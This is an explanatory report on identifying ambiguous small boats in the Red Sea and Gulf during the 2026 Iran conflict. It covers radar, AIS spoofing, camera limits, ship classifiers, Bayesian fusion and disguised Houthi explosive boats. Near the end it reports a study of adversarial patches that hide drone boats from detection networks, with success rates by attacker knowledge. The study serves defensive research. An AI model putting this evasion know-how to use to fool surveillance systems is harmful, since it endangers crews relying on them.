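# Autonomous maritime defense and the problem of ambiguous civilian vessels

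## Warships, drone boats and civilian traffic in the Red Sea and the Gulf

Autonomous maritime defense protects ships, ports and sea lanes with sensors, weapons and uncrewed boats that do part of their work without a person directing each step. In the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf, much of the difficulty comes from small boats, because fishermen, smugglers and attackers use similar ones.

Suppose a destroyer is crossing the Gulf of Oman at dusk when its radar picks up a small boat four nautical miles away. The boat isn't transmitting on the automatic identification system (AIS), by which a vessel broadcasts its own name, type, position and course. Then it turns towards the warship and speeds up. Its skipper might be a fisherman trying to divert a ship that is about to run over his nets. He might be going home and not looking, carrying smuggled fuel, or reporting the destroyer's position to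 a missile crew ashore. The boat might also be an uncrewed drone loaded with explosives. The missing AIS signal doesn't distinguish between these cases, because international rules require AIS only on larger ships and anyone can switch a set off.

Naval crews call any object their sensors have detected and are tracking a *contact*. A contact is *ambiguous* when the available evidence does not settle its identity or purpose. The time a crew has to settle these depends on the *closing rate*, the speed at which the distance between the contact and the protected ship shrinks. A boat four nautical miles from a stationary ship and approaching at 30 knots will reach it in eight minutes. If the captain wants to stop the boat no nearer than one mile, the crew has six minutes to look, call, warn and decide. If the ship instead moves directly away at 15 knots, the closing rate halves and the crew has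 twelve minutes, provided there is enough open water.

The crew can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a harmless contact that the crew flags or treats as a threat. A *missed threat* is a hostile contact that the crew treats as harmless until it is too late to respond. Given the same evidence, a crew that fires sooner will have fewer missed threats and more false alarms.

Software can carry out some of these steps. A crew can load its combat system with a *doctrine statement*, an if-then rule that makes the system identify or engage contacts automatically. US policy defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

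### Who is on the water

Large merchant ships are the easiest traffic to describe because official figures exist for them. Before 2026, the Strait of Hormuz, a channel about 34 kilometres wide that joins the Gulf to the open ocean, carried around a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. In April 2026, with the strait largely shut, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, reported about 2,000 ships and 20,000 mariners stranded inside the Gulf. Traffic later recovered in part. *Hormuz blockade* (Hilotin, 2026) reported on 30 July that US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, had counted 1,000 ships through the strait.

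Counts like these tend to miss small craft, but the most useful figure would be the number of harmless small boats a warship passes for each hostile one.

Most of the harmless vessels are skiffs and dhows. A skiff is a light open boat, normally with an outboard motor. Dhows are the region's traditional wooden vessels, used for fishing, cargo and sometimes smuggling. The EU's naval mission in the western Indian Ocean runs operations against drug, charcoal and weapons traffickers, according to MSCIO's *Industry Releasable Threat Assessment* (2025). The mission wrote the assessment with the Combined Maritime Forces, a naval partnership of 38 nations. The assessment also records that robbers off Somalia hijacked three Yemeni-owned fishing boats in February and March 2025, held them for a few days and let them go. Pirates can also keep such a boat and use it as a mothership, a base from which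 skiffs attack ships farther offshore. The mothership is still a real fishing boat, and its original crew may be aboard as captives.

Iran has a conventional navy and a second navy run by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC, or the Guard), a separate military force. The Guard's navy relies heavily on small, fast boats. In the spring of 2026, President Trump said that US forces had destroyed 158 Iranian naval vessels and that only small, high-speed attack boats remained in service. The figure comes from Trump, but Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) also describes heavy losses to the conventional fleet early in the war.

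Some of the boats working for the Guard carry no weapons. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Forces Destroy Iranian-Linked Dhow Accused of Targeting Navy Ships*, cites Reuters reporting that Iranian forces have put unarmed spotters on small vessels to pick out merchant ships for attack, and links the practice to damage to Iran's coastal surveillance network. A spotter on a dhow with binoculars and a radio takes the place of a wrecked radar station, and the vessel's hull and cargo may give no sign of his role.

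An *uncrewed surface vessel* (USV) is a boat with nobody aboard, steered by a remote operator, its own software, or both. The Houthis, an armed Yemeni movement that Iran backs, have used explosive USVs against shipping. On 29 November 2026 US forces struck a USV in the Strait of Hormuz that CENTCOM attributed to the Guard and suspected of laying mines. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization, gave Newsweek several reasons to expect more USVs. They are cheap compared with crewed warships, they work well against undefended merchant ships, and Iran already has programs to build on. They also cost the defender far more to counter than they cost Iran to send.

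The US Navy has also sent small USVs with cameras and other sensors around the region since 2021. During the 2026 war, the Pentagon has used sea drones to hunt mines and an uncrewed vessel to help rescue the two-person crew of a downed helicopter. An observer therefore can't tell from an empty cockpit whose boat it is, or whether it carries a camera or a warhead.

### From the Tanker War to the blockade

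During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq attacked each other's oil trade in the Gulf, in what became known as the Tanker War. Iraq attacked five merchant vessels in 1981. In 1987 Iraq carried out 88 attacks and Iran 91, according to the Atlantic Council's *What attacks on shipping mean for the global maritime order*. That summer the United States put its own flag on Kuwaiti tankers and began escorting them. By the time the war ended in 1988, attacks had damaged 340 merchant vessels and left more than 320 mariners dead, injured or missing.

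In 1984, mines struck nearly twenty ships in the Red Sea. Egyptian and Western authorities later traced the mines to the *Ghat*, a Libyan-flagged merchant vessel that had looked like ordinary cargo traffic.

The 1990s and 2000s were quieter, apart from piracy and a few terrorist attacks. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program, and Iran soon began harassing merchant ships around Hormuz. On 19 July 2019 the Guard seized the British-flagged tanker *Stena Impero*, alleging that it had hit a fishing boat, but the Atlantic Council found no evidence for the allegation.

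In November 2023, shortly after the war between Israel and Hamas began, the Houthis started attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. American, British and other European warships came to defend the route, but the attacks continued, and eight months later many shipping companies were still sending vessels around the southern tip of Africa. A lull in early 2025 ended when the United States began new air strikes on Houthi areas on 15 March and the Houthis resumed operations at sea. MSCIO had recorded no new attack on a merchant ship by 20 March and thought the Houthis might be concentrating on warships.

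On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded in part by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked and boarded merchant ships and laid mines. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, but talks then failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that in mid-June both governments announced a framework for ending the war, which had by then killed thousands. The United States lifted the blockade on 18 June.

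The peace lasted about three weeks. In early July the Guard attacked three commercial vessels in two days, and the United States responded with strikes on Iran, according to CBS News' *U.S. launches strikes against Iran to retaliate for attacks on 3 tankers* (2026). The blockade resumed on 14 July. American bombing paused again late that month after nearly two weeks, according to ABC News' *Airstrikes have paused and talks are pressing forward* (2026), but attacks on shipping continued. Two more cargo ships were confirmed on 14 October to have sunk near Hormuz after separate projectile attacks.

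Tensions rose in the Red Sea over the same period. On 20 July the Houthis declared a maritime embargo against Saudi Arabia. On 11 August an attack on the small cargo ship *Tihamah* in the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the sea's southern end, killed four of its crew. Yemen's transport ministry blamed the Houthis, who had not claimed the attack when MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) appeared. In the autumn Houthi forces were gaining ground along Yemen's western coast and moving towards the strait.

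The blockade was still in force in early December 2026. On 11 November, Israel National News' *US CENTCOM* (2026) reported that CENTCOM said it had turned away nearly 150 ships and let about 115 others through on humanitarian grounds. On 3 December, Stephen's *US challenges Iran over Hormuz blockade* (2026) described the situation as a "fragile ceasefire" and reported that Iranian commanders had warned they would soon act to break the blockade.

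Merchant ships in the strait still seem to be in danger despite the ceasefire. UANI's *Iran Shipping Update* (2026), from an American advocacy group that campaigns against Iran's nuclear program, described increased Iranian attacks on shipping on 4 December. A day later Press TV's *IRGC vows ‘complete halt to regional oil exports’* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reported the Guard's threat and a blast on another tanker. Neither source is neutral, but the danger to shipping seems credible because they describe it from opposing sides.

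### Where "gray zone" fits

Writers on maritime security often call all of this *gray zone* activity, meaning hostile activity kept below the level of open war, often by actors who can deny their role. The term fits the *Ghat* very well, and it also fits the ship seizures of 2019. Another example occurred on 24 January 2025, when a small military craft in the Gulf shone a green laser at a merchant ship's bridge and repeatedly hailed the ship, telling it to turn towards Iranian waters. Such incidents put pressure on a ship without giving its defenders an obvious reason to shoot.

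The idea of conflict below the level of war fits the other cases poorly. The Tanker War was part of a declared conflict between two states that openly attacked each other's trade. The Houthi campaign is also hard to describe as below war, because one side fires missiles at warships and the other bombs launch sites ashore, even if a single unclaimed attack like the one on the *Tihamah* leaves room for denial. Since 28 February 2026, there has been open war in the Gulf, interrupted by truces.

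Open war makes clear which state is hostile, but not which boats belong to it. The fighting may have made identification harder, because American forces have destroyed many of the large grey warships and fixed radar sites that are easy to recognize. That leaves more of the work to speedboats, dhows and USVs. This is an inference, but reports of spotters on small vessels support it.

Some acts inside the war, most clearly the use of mines, also remain in the gray zone. The Jerusalem Post's *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz* reports that the Guard's navy attributed a tanker fire off Oman to a mine on a route that Iran considers unauthorized. The victim of a mine has no attacking boat to identify. Whoever laid the mine may have left days earlier in a vessel that looked like a fishing boat.

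### Identity, intent and permitted response

What a vessel is, what its operators intend, and what a warship may do about it are separate questions, though people who argue about these encounters often treat them as one. The answers depend on different evidence, and any one of them can be clear while the others are not.

*Identity* covers the type of vessel, its owner and the people aboard, if any. Crews judge it from radar, cameras, AIS and intelligence reports. A camera may show beyond doubt that a contact is a dhow, but this can be of little use, because the dhow may be fishing, smuggling or spotting for the Guard.

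*Intent* has to be inferred mainly from a vessel's behavior: its course, speed, closing rate and reaction to radio calls. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the ship or those it protects. *Hostile intent* is the threat of an imminent use of force, inferred from what a contact does. That inference can be wrong because innocent boats do many of the same things. MSCIO's signs of suspicious activity include an unusual number of crew, unusual equipment, several skiffs together, high speed and the appearance of having nobody aboard. These are sensible reasons for a merchant captain to send in a report, but several would also fit a group of fishermen hurrying home with their gear on deck.

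A captain can sometimes judge intent without knowing who built or sent a boat, as when one with no visible crew follows every turn the destroyer makes and keeps closing. In other cases the captain knows who owns the boat but not what its crew intends. The crew of a Guard speedboat flying its flag may be planning to attack, to frighten a tanker or merely to take photographs.

*Permitted response* depends on law, on the *rules of engagement* (the orders on when, against whom and how a force may use weapons), and on what else is possible in the time left. A *graduated response* is a sequence of steps from radio call to lethal fire, each taken if the one before fails and time allows. *Disabling fire*, which comes near the end of that sequence, is aimed at a vessel's engine or steering to stop it without sinking it. By 10 October 2026, US forces had disabled four commercial vessels this way since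 the blockade resumed. Nobody took the ships for attackers, and the stated reason for firing was that they had tried to run the blockade. A ship with a known identity and no hostile intent in the military sense could therefore still come under fire.

The hijacked fishing boat is a civilian vessel with civilians aboard, but the men who control it mean harm. A captain deciding what force to use therefore has reason both to hold back and to act. US forces had more freedom to use force against the dhow they destroyed in the Gulf of Oman on 6 October because they took its crew off first. CENTCOM alleged that the dhow was used for surveillance and to help target American warships. Schuler notes that CENTCOM neither named the vessel nor described the surveillance, so outsiders know how US forces responded but can't check the judgment of intent behind the response.

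The distinction between identity, intent and authorization also matters for software. A program that labels a radar track or camera image "dhow" has at best identified the vessel. To act on that label, a weapon system also needs a rule for inferring intent and encoded instructions on what its commanders have authorized. An error in any of the three can lead the system to sink a fishing boat or let an attacker through.

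## How sensors detect and classify a small boat

The destroyer in the Gulf of Oman first detected the small boat as a radar echo. Before anyone can judge what the boat's operators intend, the crew and their equipment have to turn that echo into a track, look for a matching AIS broadcast, get a picture of the boat and classify it. Each step relies on the output of earlier ones, so the captain can end up taking an early error as fact.

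### The radar echo

A radar sends out pulses and measures how much energy comes back from each small patch of sea. A detector then marks the patches where the return exceeds a threshold. An antenna 25 metres up has a line of sight to a boat one metre high out to about 13 nautical miles, so the curve of the earth doesn't hide the boat at four. The boat is still hard to detect because it reflects very little and the sea around it reflects a lot.

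Steel reflects radar well. Wood and fiberglass let much of the radar energy through, so most of the echo from a boat made of them comes from the engine, the metal fittings and the people. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with a shore radar on the Trondheim Fjord in Norway. One of the test boats was 4.7 metres long, low in the water and made of non-conductive material. Nearly all of its echo came from the outboard motor and the two people aboard.

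Waves also return radar energy, called sea clutter. In rough water the clutter is stronger and comes in spikes, and a single breaking wave can return as strong an echo as a skiff. Many detectors set their threshold from the echoes of surrounding patches of sea to keep the number of false detections steady. In rougher seas the threshold rises, and the boat's echo may no longer exceed it. A low hull can also disappear behind wave crests for several sweeps. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026) describes a neural network that learns what empty sea looks like without giving the spikes too much weight, but it treats reliable detection of weak targets as a problem that remains unsolved.

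Herrmann and colleagues ran one radar recording through trackers with different thresholds. The high-threshold tracker produced no false tracks, but it never detected the plastic boat or a stationary fishing boat. The low-threshold tracker found most of the vessels but also produced many short-lived false tracks from waves. The group's own method skips the threshold for weak targets and adds up the raw returns over many sweeps, so it can detect a faint echo that keeps moving as a boat would. It detected the plastic boat about two minutes and two kilometres earlier than the low-threshold tracker. Those figures imply a speed of roughly 30 knots, the same as the boat approaching the destroyer, whose captain had six minutes in all. The wind was light that day and the radar was on land, so results would likely be worse on a ship rolling in a swell.

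### From echoes to a track

The tracker estimates the boat's position, course and speed from detections in successive sweeps. It predicts where the boat should be next, normally by assuming a constant velocity. It then looks for a detection near that spot and shifts its estimate part of the way towards that detection.

A sensor can locate a boat from one detection, but it needs several to estimate the boat's speed well. The Trondheim tracker allowed for a typical range error of 37.5 metres on each sweep, with sweeps 2.5 seconds apart. A closing rate calculated from two sweeps would therefore have an error of about 41 knots, too large to be useful for a 30-knot boat. Fitting a straight line to the ranges from a minute of sweeps would bring the error below one knot if the errors were independent and the boat held its course. If the boat weaves, the estimate lags behind its actual motion. Trackers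 can also mix up the tracks of two boats that pass close together, or lose a boat for a few sweeps and then treat it as a new contact with no history.

### Matching the track with AIS

The software next compares the radar track with incoming AIS reports. If a report matches the track closely enough in position, course and speed, the software assigns the contact the name and vessel type in that report. If no report matches, the display shows the contact without AIS data.

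Small craft often have no AIS match, since the AIS rule covers mainly larger ships. IMO's *AIS transponders* gives the minimum size as 300 gross tonnage for ships on international voyages and 500 for cargo ships on domestic ones, but the rule covers passenger ships of any size. In the Trondheim trial, the radar detected three fishing vessels that had no AIS.

A missing AIS signal is weak evidence even about a large ship. Larger ships are supposed to keep AIS on, but in 2026 many had a good reason not to. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advisories to merchant ships in the region, warned on 12 November that Iranian attacks and hailing particularly affected vessels with AIS on. Hilotin reported in *Hormuz shipping mystery* that tankers loading Saudi oil were switching AIS off while loadings rose sevenfold.

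A broadcast isn't strong evidence either, because the people aboard enter the ship's name and type themselves. On 22 November 2026 a large Iranian tanker called the *Khat Shekan* appeared on tracking websites, and by the next day it had apparently sailed through the American blockade. Analysts in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) thought the ship probably did not exist. It had no earlier voyages and no IMO number, the permanent identifier of a merchant ship. Its radio identity number matched nothing in the IMO's database, and several other tracking services had no trace of it. Other vessels use the identities of scrapped ships or claim a flag that isn't theirs. In August 2026 UKMTO, the British office that takes security reports from merchant ships, listed about 40 flags for recent Hormuz transits in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026)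 and marked five of them as false.

These tricks work best on people far away. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) makes this point about sanctioned tankers, which falsify their positions to mislead satellite trackers and regulators. Anyone near the tanker can see it. A warship on the spot could have checked for the *Khat Shekan* with its radar. A false fishing-boat identity on a real small boat is harder to catch, because radar would confirm that a small boat is there.

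### What jamming did to AIS in the Gulf

An AIS set can also broadcast a false position without anyone aboard intending it. The set takes its position from the ship's satellite receiver, usually GPS. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver loses its position. *Spoofing* replaces the signal with a stronger counterfeit, so the receiver calculates a wrong position. As Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* explains, AIS then broadcasts that false position to every ship and shore station in range. News reports often use "jamming" for both.

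Raymaker and colleagues looked for the pattern in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, recorded between November 2024 and February 2025. They flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and jumps of more than five kilometres from the predicted path, then kept the places where many unrelated ships showed these errors together. That left 31 zones, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing. In 14 zones the false tracks ran in straight lines. In 11 the ships seemed to sail in near-perfect circles, and in one they all seemed to jump to the area around an airport in Jordan. The Hormuz zone was already active more than a year before the war.

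In June 2025, around the fighting between Israel and Iran, interference in the Gulf affected about 1,600 vessels, and on the peak day it affected nearly a quarter of those in the region (The Maritime Executive, *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz*, 2025). In the first days of the 2026 war, Lloyd's List counted 655 affected cargo ships and 1,735 separate events, most lasting three to four hours. On 10 March, ships off the Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards Hormuz (Schuler, *Electronic Fog of War*, 2026). Two months later, about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, signaling speeds of nearly 50 knots but not moving (Insurance Journal, *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate*, 2026). UKMTO found that interference in August was still below its March peak, but by mid-November it was affecting up to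 1,000 ships a day (Harding, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026). These counts come from different firms and cover different vessels, so they don't establish a trend.

Experts suspected that much of the interference came from Gulf states defending themselves against Iranian drones, so a scrambled position isn't a sign of hostility towards the ship that reports it. A tanker broadcasting normally can appear to the destroyer as a radar contact with no AIS, while its AIS position is plotted in a desert. Small shifts may be worse, because the five-kilometre test would miss a one-kilometre error, which could be enough to attach a fishing boat's name to the contact next to it.

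The EU's naval mission advised ships in March to rely on radar and eyesight instead of GPS. That is sensible, though radar isn't fully independent of GPS. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) notes that GPS also sets shipboard clocks and keeps radar equipment's timing stable.

### How much of the boat a camera sees

With radar giving the direction, the crew can point a camera. An infrared camera records heat instead of light, so it works at night and may pick out a warm engine. The output of either is a grid of pixels, and the number that fall on the boat depends on range and zoom. For an image *N* pixels wide with a field of view θ, an object of width *L* at range *R* covers

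$$\text{pixels} = \frac{N \, L}{2R \tan(\theta/2)}$$

The table applies this to a boat 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and an image 1,920 pixels across. It assumes clear air and a perfectly steady lens.

| Range (nautical miles) | Wide view (60°), side-on | Zoomed view (5°), side-on | Zoomed view (5°), bow-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 59 | 15 |
| 1 | 9 | 119 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 237 | 59 |

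The last column matters most, because a boat heading for the ship shows its bow. At four miles the operator gets only seven pixels, even at full zoom, and haze, spray and vibration reduce the detail further. The zoomed camera also covers only a twelfth of the wide view, so it depends on radar to point it at the boat.

Satellite images can lack the detail needed to classify a small boat. *Explaining raw data complexity to improve satellite onboard processing* (2025) used images in which each pixel covered two metres, so a ten-metre boat would be five pixels long. The neural networks could not classify small vessels accurately, and the researchers kept only the six largest of their 53 vessel classes.

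### What the classifiers have learned

Ships are labeled by a neural network trained on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each vessel and often named its type. Convolutional networks use small filters to detect edges and combine them into shapes, while transformers also compare distant parts of the picture. Both kinds of network draw boxes on a new image and give each box a class and a score.

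What these networks can recognize depends on their training images. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares public image sets and introduces a new one. It classes objects covering less than 32 by 32 pixels as small and those covering more than 96 by 96 as large. Some of the public sets include categories for things other than ships.

| Image set | Year | Images | Categories | Small objects | Large objects |
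|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | 2017 | 20,367 | 10 | 10.1% | 41.0% |
| SeaShips, public part | 2018 | 7,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 91.3% |
| WaterScenes | 2023 | 54,120 | 7 | 26.3% | 28.7% |
| MVDD13 | 2024 | 35,474 | 13 | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| WUTDet | 2026 | 100,576 | 1 | 34.8% | 22.3% |

The MVDD13 dataset has 13 categories but almost no small objects, while WUTDet has more than 130,000 small ships, all labeled "ship". Liang and colleagues give two reasons for using a single label. A navigation system can avoid a ship without identifying its type, and small ships appear in too little detail for anyone to label their types reliably. But those small, distant boats are the ones a naval user needs to classify. The datasets' geographic coverage is also limited. SMD was recorded in Singapore, and SeaShips comes from port cameras that recorded six kinds of inland vessel, so a model trained on either is unlikely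 to learn about Gulf dhows.

Liang and colleagues then tested 20 detectors on WUTDet and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the ships, draws fewer false boxes and places its boxes tightly. The best one, a transformer, scored 88.4 on large ships, 73.1 on medium ones and 56.7 on small ones. In the zoomed view above, a bow-on boat still counts as small at one mile, the nearest the captain wants it to come. One of the weaker detectors improved from 3.7 to 34.5 on small ships when it received larger images. These scores only measure how well a detector finds ships, which is easier than telling a fishing skiff from an attack boat.

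Accuracy figures by class look better, but they mostly describe big vessels. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) reports that a network found 97% of the 37 bulk carriers in a test on satellite images, and that 96% of its bulk-carrier labels were right. The network also found both cargo ships in the test.

### Boats that are not on the list

Most classifiers have a fixed list of classes. The network gives each class a raw score *z*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

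$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list is fishing boat, cargo ship and patrol boat, and the camera records an explosive USV of a new design. The probabilities for those three classes must still add up to one, so the USV will be classified as one of them, possibly with high probability. Scores of 12, 8 and 7 make the contact a fishing boat with 98% probability, and so do scores of 2, −2 and −3, because only the differences between the scores count. In the second case the picture didn't closely resemble anything on the list, but converting the scores to probabilities discards that information.

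One remedy is *abstention*, which lets the software answer "unknown" when its top probability is too low. If a wrong label is ten times as bad as an "unknown", the software should abstain when that probability is below 90%. This helps with blurred pictures and close calls, but it would not catch the 98% fishing boat. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant for such cases. It checks whether the input resembles the training data at all, for example by measuring the size of the raw scores or how far the network's internal description of the picture is from those of the training pictures.

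Neither method identifies the unknown boat. An unfamiliar but harmless dhow will set off the check as readily as a new weapon, and an attack boat built to look like a fishing boat may not set it off at all. A 2026 study of disguised boats tested this second problem directly. The crew can wait for a better picture of an "unknown", since halving the range doubles the number of pixels across the boat, but closing from four miles to two at 30 knots takes four of the captain's six minutes.

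### Unusual behavior

The picture may not be enough to classify a contact, so surveillance systems also look at how it moves. An anomaly detector learns from past traffic which courses and speeds are common in each patch of sea, and flags tracks that would be rare there. Simpler versions use fixed rules, like the tests that Raymaker and colleagues applied to AIS data. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the median share of vessels flagged by those rules was below 0.1%, partly because a ship had to look wrong in at least 70% of its reports over half an hour. A half-hour test is too slow for the boat approaching the destroyer, which would arrive in eight minutes.

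In the Gulf, past traffic is also a poor guide to what is normal now. UKMTO reported 39 full transits of Hormuz on AIS in the week to 7 August 2026, about 4% of the pre-war average, and none used the official shipping lanes. Ships were abandoning transits halfway or switching to the northern route after attacks on others. A model trained on 2025 traffic would flag nearly all of these ships as abnormal, and one that turned round after its captain saw a tanker hit would look especially unusual. Most small boats were never in the traffic histories at all, because these come largely from AIS.

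Even a complete record of past traffic would only show that a boat's movement is rare. A boat moves unusually when its engine is failing, or when its skipper is avoiding a patrol or chasing a drifting net. An attacker can follow the usual fishing route at the usual speed until the last mile. An anomaly flag is therefore useful for deciding where to point the camera, but it is weak evidence of hostile intent.

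### Combining the signs

A *Bayesian network* can combine the crew's evidence, such as a radar track, a missing AIS signal, a poor picture and an anomaly flag, into a single estimate. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) defines it as a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and a table of conditional probabilities gives its strength. When the crew or the sensors enter observations, an algorithm updates the probabilities of the other variables, including the contact's purpose.

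Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of attackers and 10% of harmless boats steer straight at the ship. Seeing a boat on that course multiplies the odds that it is an attacker by nine. If 95% of attackers and 90% of harmless small boats have no AIS, its absence multiplies the odds by less than 1.06. The final odds also depend on the starting odds, which reflect how rare attackers are among the boats in those waters.

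The arrows matter when several signs share a cause. If a contact's AIS position and AIS speed both disagree with the radar, and either mismatch alone would triple the odds of deception, multiplying the two raises the odds ninefold. But one false satellite fix can produce both errors, in which case together they raise the odds threefold at most. A network with a variable for interference can represent this shared cause. If forty other ships nearby show the same displacement, spoofing in the area becomes the likely explanation, and the estimate of this contact's purpose stays almost unchanged.

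The tables of probabilities are the weak point. They can come from data or from experts, but confirmed attacks by small boats are few, and an attacker can study the signs and avoid them. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues describe a partial check, in which each probability is varied over a plausible interval to see how far the result moves. If the estimate for the boat off the destroyer's bow ranges from 5% to 60%, the captain should know that. The network also has a fixed list of possible purposes. If the list contains only fishing and attack, the network has to classify a smuggler running for the coast as one or the other.

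## Telling a disguised attack boat from the boat it imitates

An attacker can control much of the evidence that a crew or its software combines to identify a boat. The Houthis have packed ordinary fishing boats with explosives, steered them by remote control and put dummies in them to look like a crew. In June 2024, armed guards on the merchant ship *Tutor* watched such a boat approach before it hit and crippled the ship.

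### The attack on the *Tutor*

On the morning of 12 June 2024, crew members on the *Tutor*, a Greek-owned bulk carrier crossing the southern Red Sea, saw what looked like a fishing vessel with two people aboard and thought it nothing unusual (Elemia 2024, The New York Times). Moments later a boat was rushing towards them. The captain, Christian Domarique, told reporters when he landed in Manila five days later that the boat "manoeuvred before chasing us" (*Tutor master reveals horror of Houthi drone boat attack*, Lloyd's List). He also explained that the guards could not fire at people they took for fishermen (*21 Pinoy seafarers back in Manila, recall ordeal*). The crew recognized the two figures as dummies only when the boat was close.

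The boat exploded against the hull near the engine room, which flooded. About four hours later an aerial drone struck the other side of the ship. CENTCOM's *Update on M/V Tutor and M/V Verbena* (2024) confirms that a USV hit the ship and that one mariner was missing. The US Navy rescued the rest of the crew, and the ship sank about a week after the attack, as ABC News' *Ship attacked by Yemen's Houthi rebels in fatal assault sinks* reported.

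Much of the newspaper coverage of the disguise goes back to one press conference, so the papers' agreement adds little evidence. A video filmed aboard the ship is better evidence. The War Zone's *First Look At Houthi Kamikaze Drone Boat That Struck Cargo Ship* describes two apparent dummies in the boat and three guards watching it for about 30 seconds. One guard looks through binoculars and the other two point their rifles at the sky. Rifle fire might have stopped the engine or set off the explosives early, but there is no way of knowing.

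### What the dummies are for

The security firm Ambrey, quoted in The War Zone, thought the dummies were significant because they raise the threshold for using force. Guards who shoot at a boat that looks crewed expect to kill someone, not just destroy property. Cardash gives a similar explanation in *Houthi USV WBIED attacks targeting merchant ships in the Red Sea, Yemen*, saying that the dummies create enough doubt to keep defenders from destroying the boat at a distance. The disguise therefore only has to work until the boat is too close to stop, as it did with the *Tutor*.

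Ambrey also suggested that dummies can draw defensive fire towards the supposed operator. In Marine Link's *Houthi Explosive Drone Boat Attacks Escalate Red Sea Danger* (2024), an official at a Greek security company said that some dummies may have been meant to look like pirates. Drawing fire might be the reason, since guards would presumably be more willing to shoot at pirates than at fishermen.

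The fishing-boat disguise is older than the 2023 campaign. Cardash, a retired Israeli bomb-disposal officer, believes the Houthis used one against the Saudi tanker *Gladiolus* in March 2020. Another case came to light in January 2024, after fishermen found a blue wooden boat drifting near the Bab el-Mandeb and dragged it ashore, where it lay among other fishing boats for a month. When nobody claimed it, villagers looked it over and noticed wires coming out of the hull. A mine-clearance team then found at least 75 kilograms of explosives under the deck. People who work on such boats every day overlooked the danger for a month, so a camera is unlikely to do better, especially since the label "fishing boat" would have been correct.

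Some explosive boats are not disguised. Eleven days after the attack on the *Tutor*, the Houthis hit the *Transworld Navigator* with a purpose-built USV. In August 2026 an Indian cargo vessel, the *Faize Noore Oliya*, sank off Yemen, and all 14 people aboard survived. The company said a USV had struck the vessel, and UKMTO passed on that account (*Indian Ship Sinks Off Yemen in Houthi Drone Boat Attack*, 2026). Schuler (2026), in *Indian Cargo Vessel Sinks After Apparent Attack Near Yemen*, notes that no group had claimed responsibility. Neither report describes the attacking boat, and there seems to be no reliable count of disguised Houthi USVs.

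### Fooling the camera with a patch

The boat that hit the *Tutor* looked like a fishing boat, but it didn't move like one once it began chasing the ship. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested whether software could use that kind of mismatch to protect a port or another fixed site. The imagined site has a radar, a shore camera, and a neural network that assigns each boat a class.

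The study first tried to attack neural networks directly with *adversarial patches*, which are printed patterns that a computer has optimized to make a network misread a picture. Reifschneider added the patches digitally to the hulls of USVs in photographs and simulated glare, spray, blur and rough seas. Without patches, the three networks found 91 to 96% of the undisguised USVs in shore pictures.

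How often a patch hid the boat depended on what the attacker knew. Attackers with full access to the target network hid the boat in 18% of attempts on one network and 23% on another. Those who could practise only on a related network of a different size succeeded in 18 to 29% of attempts, and those who practised on a network of a different design succeeded in 5 to 8%. Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 pictures, so the small differences mean little, and the 29% does not show that an attacker gains by knowing less. Severe glare or spray raised the rates by up to 22 percentage points.

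None of the 420 attempts made a network label a USV as a harmless boat. Earlier work on cars had changed the label from "car" to "bus" in over 90% of trials, and Reifschneider could not establish why the results for boats were so different. The study tested only one method of making patches, on a few dozen pictures, so relabeling may still be possible.

A boat hidden from the camera software is easier to deal with than a mislabeled one because it still returns a radar echo. A *presence check* raises an alarm when the radar is tracking something that the software hasn't found, so a patch that hides the boat can draw attention to it. The check depends on good radar tracking, because it might also raise an alarm for every false track that waves produce.

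A boat labeled "fishing boat" passes the presence check, because the radar and the camera agree that something is there. The Houthis can get that label with a real fishing boat and two dummies, without knowing anything about the network. Reifschneider therefore assumed in the rest of the study that the disguise had worked.

### Comparing the label with the motion

The proposed defense compares a boat's class, identified from camera images, with its motion, measured by radar. If the network classifies the vessel as a pleasure boat, the software checks whether pleasure boats normally move that way. Reifschneider took the idea from PercepGuard, a system for self-driving cars that checks the motion of road users against their class. PercepGuard gets both the class and the motion from the camera, so an attack on the camera can corrupt both. Radar measures motion independently of the camera, and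 the attacker can change that measurement only by driving the boat differently.

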